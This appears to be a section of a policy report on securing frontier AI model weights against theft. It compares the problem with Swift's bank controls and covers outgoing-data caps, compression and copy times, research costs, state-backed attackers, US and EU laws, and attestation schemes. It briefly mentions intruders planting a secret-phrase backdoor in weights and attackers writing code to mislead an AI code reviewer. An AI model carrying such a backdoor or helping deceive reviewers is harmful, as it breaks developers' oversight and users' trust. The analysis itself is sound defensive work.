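A stolen model loses value with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. After 16 months, a rival could train an equally good model with about a quarter of the computing. Delaying the theft of a model therefore helps its developer, whereas a bank gains little if a thief takes its money next year instead of this year.

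### How long a copy takes

The developer's one great advantage over a bank is that model weights are much larger than payment orders, so a cap on outgoing data can slow their theft. At two bytes each, the example model's 1.05 trillion weights take up 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits. Copying them out at 10 megabits a second takes about 19 days. A one-kilobyte payment order crosses the same link in less than a thousandth of a second, so a cap would not stop a thief from sending one.

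The cap, like the daily payment limit at the example bank's correspondent, works only if the administrators a thief might impersonate can't change it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce it.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights first. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, though this usually lowers its quality. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks the file to a quarter of its size.

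| Total limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the full file | Time at four bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 12 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 4.9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days |

Whether 19 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer notices the intruder. An intruder who stayed hidden for a year, as some have at Swift's customers, and used the full 10 megabits a second could copy the example model almost 19 times. To make one copy take a year, the developer would have to set the cap at about half a megabit a second. The cap gives the developer time to detect a theft, but is of little use if the theft goes undetected.

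The cap must be high enough for legitimate traffic. A token of text is about four and a half bytes, so 10 megabits a second carries nearly 280,000 tokens a second before any overhead, which is plenty for 300 researchers. A popular public service might send out 10 million tokens a second, which needs 360 megabits a second, and at that rate an intruder could take the full model in 13 hours. Splitting the service among 36 zones, each capped at 10 megabits a second, helps if the intruder reaches only one of them. An intruder who reaches all of them can take a different part of the model from each and still finish in 13 hours.

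RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, each side may be right about a different environment, since a low cap is realistic for training and internal research but much harder to reconcile with a large public service. For such a service, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing what has to leave the zone, for example by sending only the model's answer without its intermediate reasoning.

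### What a cap misses

A cap covers only the connections that the developer knows about, so a forgotten maintenance link or a mobile modem that somebody has plugged into a server may have no limit. If a zone has four exits and the developer limits each to 10 megabits a second, a thief who uses all four can copy the weights in under five days. Logs, backups and monitoring data also leave over the network, so the developer has to count them towards one total.

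The thief can also carry the weights out, since a 2.1-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Such drives are part of normal work under the SL5 draft, which bars enclaves from connecting to each other directly and requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. The example developer would send each new version to its two serving sites this way. It has to keep the decryption key apart from the drive and have two people make, carry and account for each drive. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times in rooms containing such systems.

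An intruder in the zone can do harm without copying the weights, either by using the model for their own purposes or by altering the weights so that the model behaves differently when its input contains a secret phrase. Altering the weights is closer to the theft at Bangladesh Bank, because the victim keeps the system but can no longer trust it. The controls that banks use to detect altered software apply fairly directly to this attack.

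Competitors can also train their own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 US officials accused the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and other companies of distilling American models. Transformer cautioned that nobody knew how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. Neither the zone nor the cap prevents distillation, because the service has to send answers to customers, but a developer can look for customers who request suspiciously many.

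The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If developers learn to build equally capable models at a tenth of the size, copying the weights out under the same cap would take about two days instead of 19.

### Hundreds of users and thousands of programs

A sceptic could object that Swift's design suits a bank because only a handful of people there need the system, whereas hundreds at an AI company work with the model every day. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

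The objection is much weaker if the developer separates using a model from reading its weights. RAND similarly argues that constrained interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity. In the example, 300 people use the model and eight can log in to the machines. Anyone who takes over a researcher's account can ask the model questions and submit signed programs, but can't open the weights file.

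Researchers who study a model's inner workings are a harder case, because they have to examine the weights themselves and often don't know in advance which ones. Thiergart and colleagues place this work inside the enclaves, where the researchers' programs can read everything but only limited results can leave.

Access by programs remains harder to secure than access by people. RAND wants the code that touches the weights to be minimal and to use as little outside software as possible. Training and serving software is large and changes often, and a flaw in any part of it could give an intruder access to the weights even if he has no permissions in the directory. A bank runs a few products that change slowly, so an AI developer that copies a bank's login controls will still have more ways around them than the bank does.

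### The cost to research

Researchers often work by trying something, looking at the result and changing a line of code. The SL5 draft prohibits interactive programming inside the enclaves and requires testing and signing before any code runs there. If each of the 300 researchers submitted ten jobs a day and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people.

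The developer can avoid most of this work by approving programs instead of individual jobs. If 95% of the jobs run an approved program with new settings, 150 jobs a day still need review, which takes three or four people a total of 25 hours. But approving programs this way adds a risk. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker may combine several permitted operations to get data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

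AI can also speed up the reviews. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. But attackers can write code to mislead an AI reviewer, as Thiergart and colleagues mention, so a person should still review any code that can read the weights.

Much research doesn't need the protected model. The developer can let people and agents experiment freely on smaller models outside the zone and bring only the promising ideas inside. This works less well for questions that arise only in the largest models. It also doesn't help developers that train one model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules on connections might make such training infeasible.

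These burdens are a good reason not to apply every measure at once. Separate logins and fewer copies disrupt researchers very little, while banning interactive work changes how they spend their days. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to adopt the full standard within six months of deciding to, but doesn't ask them to adopt it now.

### Attackers backed by states

Swift wrote its controls for thieves who enter through an office PC and work their way to the payment server. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. A separate directory does not address the possibility that such an opponent bribes an administrator, tampers with a chip before delivery or picks up the faint radio signals that computers emit.

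State-backed attackers sometimes use simple methods, however. The Bangladesh Bank thieves, whom the US government links to North Korea, got in with job-application emails. A capable attacker has no reason to use a difficult method while an easy one still works, so closing the easy routes is worthwhile against states too. It forces states to spend more and take greater risks, and it keeps out the many attackers who have no other way in.

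It is uncertain how much protection developers now offer against such groups. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered organised criminals and state programmes that attack many targets at once, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. The Bangladesh Bank thieves prepared for more than a year, so an equally patient operation against Anthropic would arguably have fallen outside the standard. The standard also excluded insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights, a group that at a bank would include the operators.

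Protecting weights from the strongest states would require more than Swift requires of anyone. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the level meant to withstand such states, was not yet achievable. It recommended developing a device for AI models similar to the HSM that guards a bank's signing keys. The device would run the model without releasing the weights. As with a bank's HSM, an intruder who controlled the systems around it could still use the model but could not steal the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also proposes protecting weights in hardware. The chips on sale in early 2026 did not provide this level of protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs were not intended to resist physical attack.

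A state that fails to get the weights may go after the developer's methods instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can gather its weights on guarded servers, but its methods are spread across documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. The methods would be enough for some attackers, if they also had the data and chips to train their own model.

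The measures also differ greatly in how long they take. A developer could probably set up a separate directory within months. Securing hardware supply chains and buildings would likely take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A developer that expects to need protection from states therefore has to start on supply chains and buildings first, even though the directory will protect it sooner.

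## What an attestation scheme for AI developers would need

An AI developer could declare each year that it protects its weights and have an independent assessor check the claim, as banks do for their Swift systems. But banks accept Swift's scheme because they need its network, and AI developers don't depend on any single organisation in the same way. A scheme for developers would therefore need another way to press them to comply, and a rule precise enough to assess.

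### Why banks go along with Swift

Swift's contract with each bank requires attestation, and other banks and the bank's supervisor add pressure to comply. Each bank can decide whether to share its attestation data, but if it refuses a correspondent's request, the correspondent may treat its payments with more suspicion.

| Pressure on a bank | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
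| A network it needs | Cloud companies and chip makers | It can use several suppliers or build its own data centres |
| A contract that requires attestation | Contracts with cloud companies and large customers | Each one has its own terms |
| Counterparties that can ask to see the attestation | Business customers and government buyers | They lose little if a thief copies the weights |
| A supervisor that Swift can inform | The EU's AI Office and new state offices | Their powers are new and mostly limited to fines |

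Counterparties are the hardest part of Swift's scheme to replace. Banks care about each other's security because they act on each other's payment orders. But a company that uses an AI model to answer its customers' emails can carry on after someone steals the weights. The people most at risk are those the thief might use the model against, and they have no contract with the developer.

Some customers have a reason to ask about a developer's security, such as a hospital that paid to have a model retrained on confidential records. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies that depend on AI tools to discuss security practices with their vendors. But each customer will ask different questions, and a developer can answer them all without letting anyone check the answers.

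### The duties developers already have

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories name the attackers they intend to withstand. If they depart from a listed security measure, they must use an alternative that achieves the same objective, much as Swift's users do.

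The closest US law to Swift's scheme is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, such a developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. It must also hire an independent auditor every year.

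The auditor checks whether the developer has written the required framework and followed it. Because the act does not set a minimum standard for weight security, a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The word "unreleased" is also open to dispute. It most naturally covers all weights the developer has not handed out, including those of a model sold only through an interface, but a developer could argue that the duty ends when the model goes on sale.

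New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) has almost the same clause on weights but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), legislators passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

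Both states' laws require a developer to report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a separate incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A thief could copy a leading model and use it quietly for years without triggering that duty. A scheme modelled on Swift's should require developers to report the theft itself.

California passed two laws on auditors in 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. California State Assembly staff called the verification organisations "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. The March 2026 version of AB 1405, as summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised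 disclosure. These laws could supply assessors for a weight-security scheme, but they don't appear to require developers to hire one.

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls concern what a model might do, such as hack into other systems, and the quoted text does not mention the theft of weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

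| Measure | Covers weight security? | Who checks | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | The developer, with the AI Office able to investigate | The AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for "unreleased" weights | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
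| New York RAISE Act | The same | No outside auditor | The public sees the framework, with redactions | The same |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if an assessment includes it | Verification organisations and registered auditors | Depends on the assessment | AB 1405, as drafted in March, provided for reports of auditors' misconduct |
| White House accord | Not expressly | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

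A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 315 covers. Publicity may matter more, since the developer must post the auditor's report on its website within 30 days of receiving it.

Congress had not changed this by the end of November 2026, but it had several proposals to consider. The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft described by DLA Piper (2026), would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Anthropic's own draft bill would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Under that bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the government could ask a court to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Poor security alone would not be grounds for a halt.

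*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that a revised version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only state laws weaker than itself, and that Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects that weight security could win votes from both parties because nobody in Congress wants China to steal American models. California published recommendations on 18 November for further legislation, including safety and security standards, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

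### A draft objective

None of these measures gives an assessor a specific result to test for. An objective on access to weights, written in the style of Swift's control 1.1, could read:

> An intruder who controls the developer's corporate login services and ordinary staff computers cannot copy protected weights out of the systems that hold them before the developer detects and stops him.

"Protected weights" would mean every full or compressed copy of an unreleased model above the legal threshold, including copies at cloud partners. "Corporate login services" would include identity providers and multi-factor servers as well as the directory. The objective does not cover bribed administrators, tampered chips, or customers who train their own models on the protected model's answers. Each of these threats would need a separate objective.

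| The developer's claim | Evidence the assessor would want | A finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| It knows where every copy is | Its inventory, compared with a search of its storage and its partners' | A forgotten checkpoint on an ordinary research cluster |
| Corporate accounts can't grant access | An attempt by a corporate administrator to give a test account read access | The test account opens a dummy weights file |
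| Two people approve each person's access | All of the past year's logins, matched with approvals | A login that nobody approved |
| Only approved programs read the weights | A list of those programs and of the people who can approve new ones | An approver who logs in with a corporate account |
| It would notice a theft in time | The measured limit on outgoing data, and the results of surprise exercises | A copy would finish before the developer reacted |

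The last test compares how long it would take to steal the weights with how long the developer takes to find and stop an intruder. Suppose the developer with 1.05 trillion weights limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, and in its slowest exercise took six days to find and stop the testers. Copying out the uncompressed weights would take 19 days, but a thief who compresses them to four bits each needs only 4.9, so the developer fails. It could pass by halving the limit, which would raise the thief's time to 9.7 days, or by finding and stopping intruders faster. A few exercises can't prove that it would catch a more careful intruder, so the assessor should want a wide margin between the two times.

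Few people are qualified to do this work. SB 315 requires an auditor to have experience of employing or hiring experts in "the safety of frontier models". Such an expert might be very good at testing whether a model gives dangerous answers but have never examined a corporate directory. An assessment of weight security would also need penetration testers.

A yearly visit is less informative at an AI developer than at a bank, because the developer may add a serving site or a cloud partner at any time. The developer should have to update its attestation when it moves protected weights to a new site.

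### An objective or a fixed rule

A scheme could replace this objective with a rule that every developer must use a separate authentication service for the systems that hold its weights, one that no corporate account can administer. An assessor could check this in days, and customers could compare developers because every "yes" would mean the same thing. The rule would suit a new field in which assessors have little experience, because it leaves them less to judge and makes it harder for a developer to sway them. Setting up such a service is also cheap compared with most of what a leading developer buys.

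However, a developer could meet the fixed rule and still lose its model to an intruder who gets his own program approved. The rule could also become obsolete. If chips can eventually run a model without releasing its weights, a developer that uses them instead of a second directory might protect its weights better and still fail the assessment.

The better choice is probably to make the objective mandatory and the separate service the default. A developer that used an alternative would have to disclose it in its attestation and show that it passes the same test. Swift would struggle to review such arguments from more than 11,000 users, but a scheme for perhaps a dozen developers could have one panel review every exception. Using one panel would also keep different assessors from reaching different verdicts on the same design.

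### What to publish and what to keep secret

Customers and authorities need to know whether the defences work, but details such as which exit has no data limit and who approves access would help a thief. SB 315 deals with this by giving the auditor more information than the public. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer can then redact the published report to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, if it can do so safely.

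Developers are likely to redact the section on weight security most heavily, so the public could learn least about it. State officials may not learn much more, because the act gives them the redacted report and lets the developer redact it even when they ask for access. However, the act exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

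A scheme could avoid this by fixing in advance what each reader gets:

- The public sees whether the developer meets the objective, when the assessor last tested it, which models the test covered and whether the developer used the default design.
- Large customers and cloud partners can ask for a summary of the method and of any weaknesses the developer has since repaired.
- The responsible authority can read the full report at the developer's offices, and hears of serious failures at once.

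If the authority reads each report at the developer's offices, it doesn't build up a collection of every company's weaknesses, which would itself be worth stealing. The assessors need protection too, because SB 315 requires the report to list everyone who took part in the audit, and that list would be useful to a spy if the developer did not redact it.

Disclosing a failure would be riskier for an AI developer than for a bank. A non-compliant bank is one of thousands on Swift, and only its counterparties and supervisor can look up its status. If one of six leading AI developers failed, thieves could learn from a public announcement which one to target first, and leaving out the name would hardly help. The authority could give the developer 90 days to fix the problem before publishing the result. Customers would unknowingly rely on an unsafe developer during that time, but an immediate announcement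 would put the weights at greater risk.

### Who could play Swift's part

Governments can compel developers to take part and can handle secret evidence. Illinois and New York already have something like Swift's rule that new users must attest before going live. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers little more than the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the specific penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, but a legislature could require it to cover weight security too. New York might not need a new law to do this, because its act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

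A state's authority is limited, however, and a federal law could override its rules. The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a new federal task force is to report within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027. A government could also buy only from developers that attest. That would resemble Swift's contract, though a developer with enough private customers could do without the sale.

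**Cloud providers** come closest to Swift's network. They already have contracts with developers, can see some of their systems and could refuse to host a model without an attestation. But they would be reluctant to turn away some of their largest customers, and some providers, such as Google, compete with those customers by developing leading models of their own. A provider also can't impartially assess a zone that its own staff administer, or enforce attestation by refusing to host a developer that runs its own data centres.

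Insurers could charge less to developers that pass an assessment. They would need to estimate how often thieves steal weights and what a theft costs, but there are no confirmed public cases to learn from. The largest losses might also fall on people outside the company, whom a developer's policy may not cover. Unless a law required insurance, a developer that objected to the assessment could go without insurance.

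**An industry body** would have the most expertise, and the companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to meet to set standards. Swift is a cooperative of its users, and a bank that breaks its rules must answer to other banks. But rival AI developers don't have to do business with one another. They would have little reason to write strict rules for themselves, and no network from which to exclude a company that failed to meet them.

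Dividing the work would avoid some of these problems. An industry body could draft the technical guidance, independent assessors could test each developer against the objective, and a government could make attestation a condition of operating. Swift similarly writes its rules under the oversight of central banks. For California's earlier transparency law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) supports a related approach in which companies design their own safety practices and public authorities verify their claims. It warns that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. If a government made attestation compulsory before there were enough qualified assessors, it would mostly collect untested claims, so it should start with trial assessments of a few developers.
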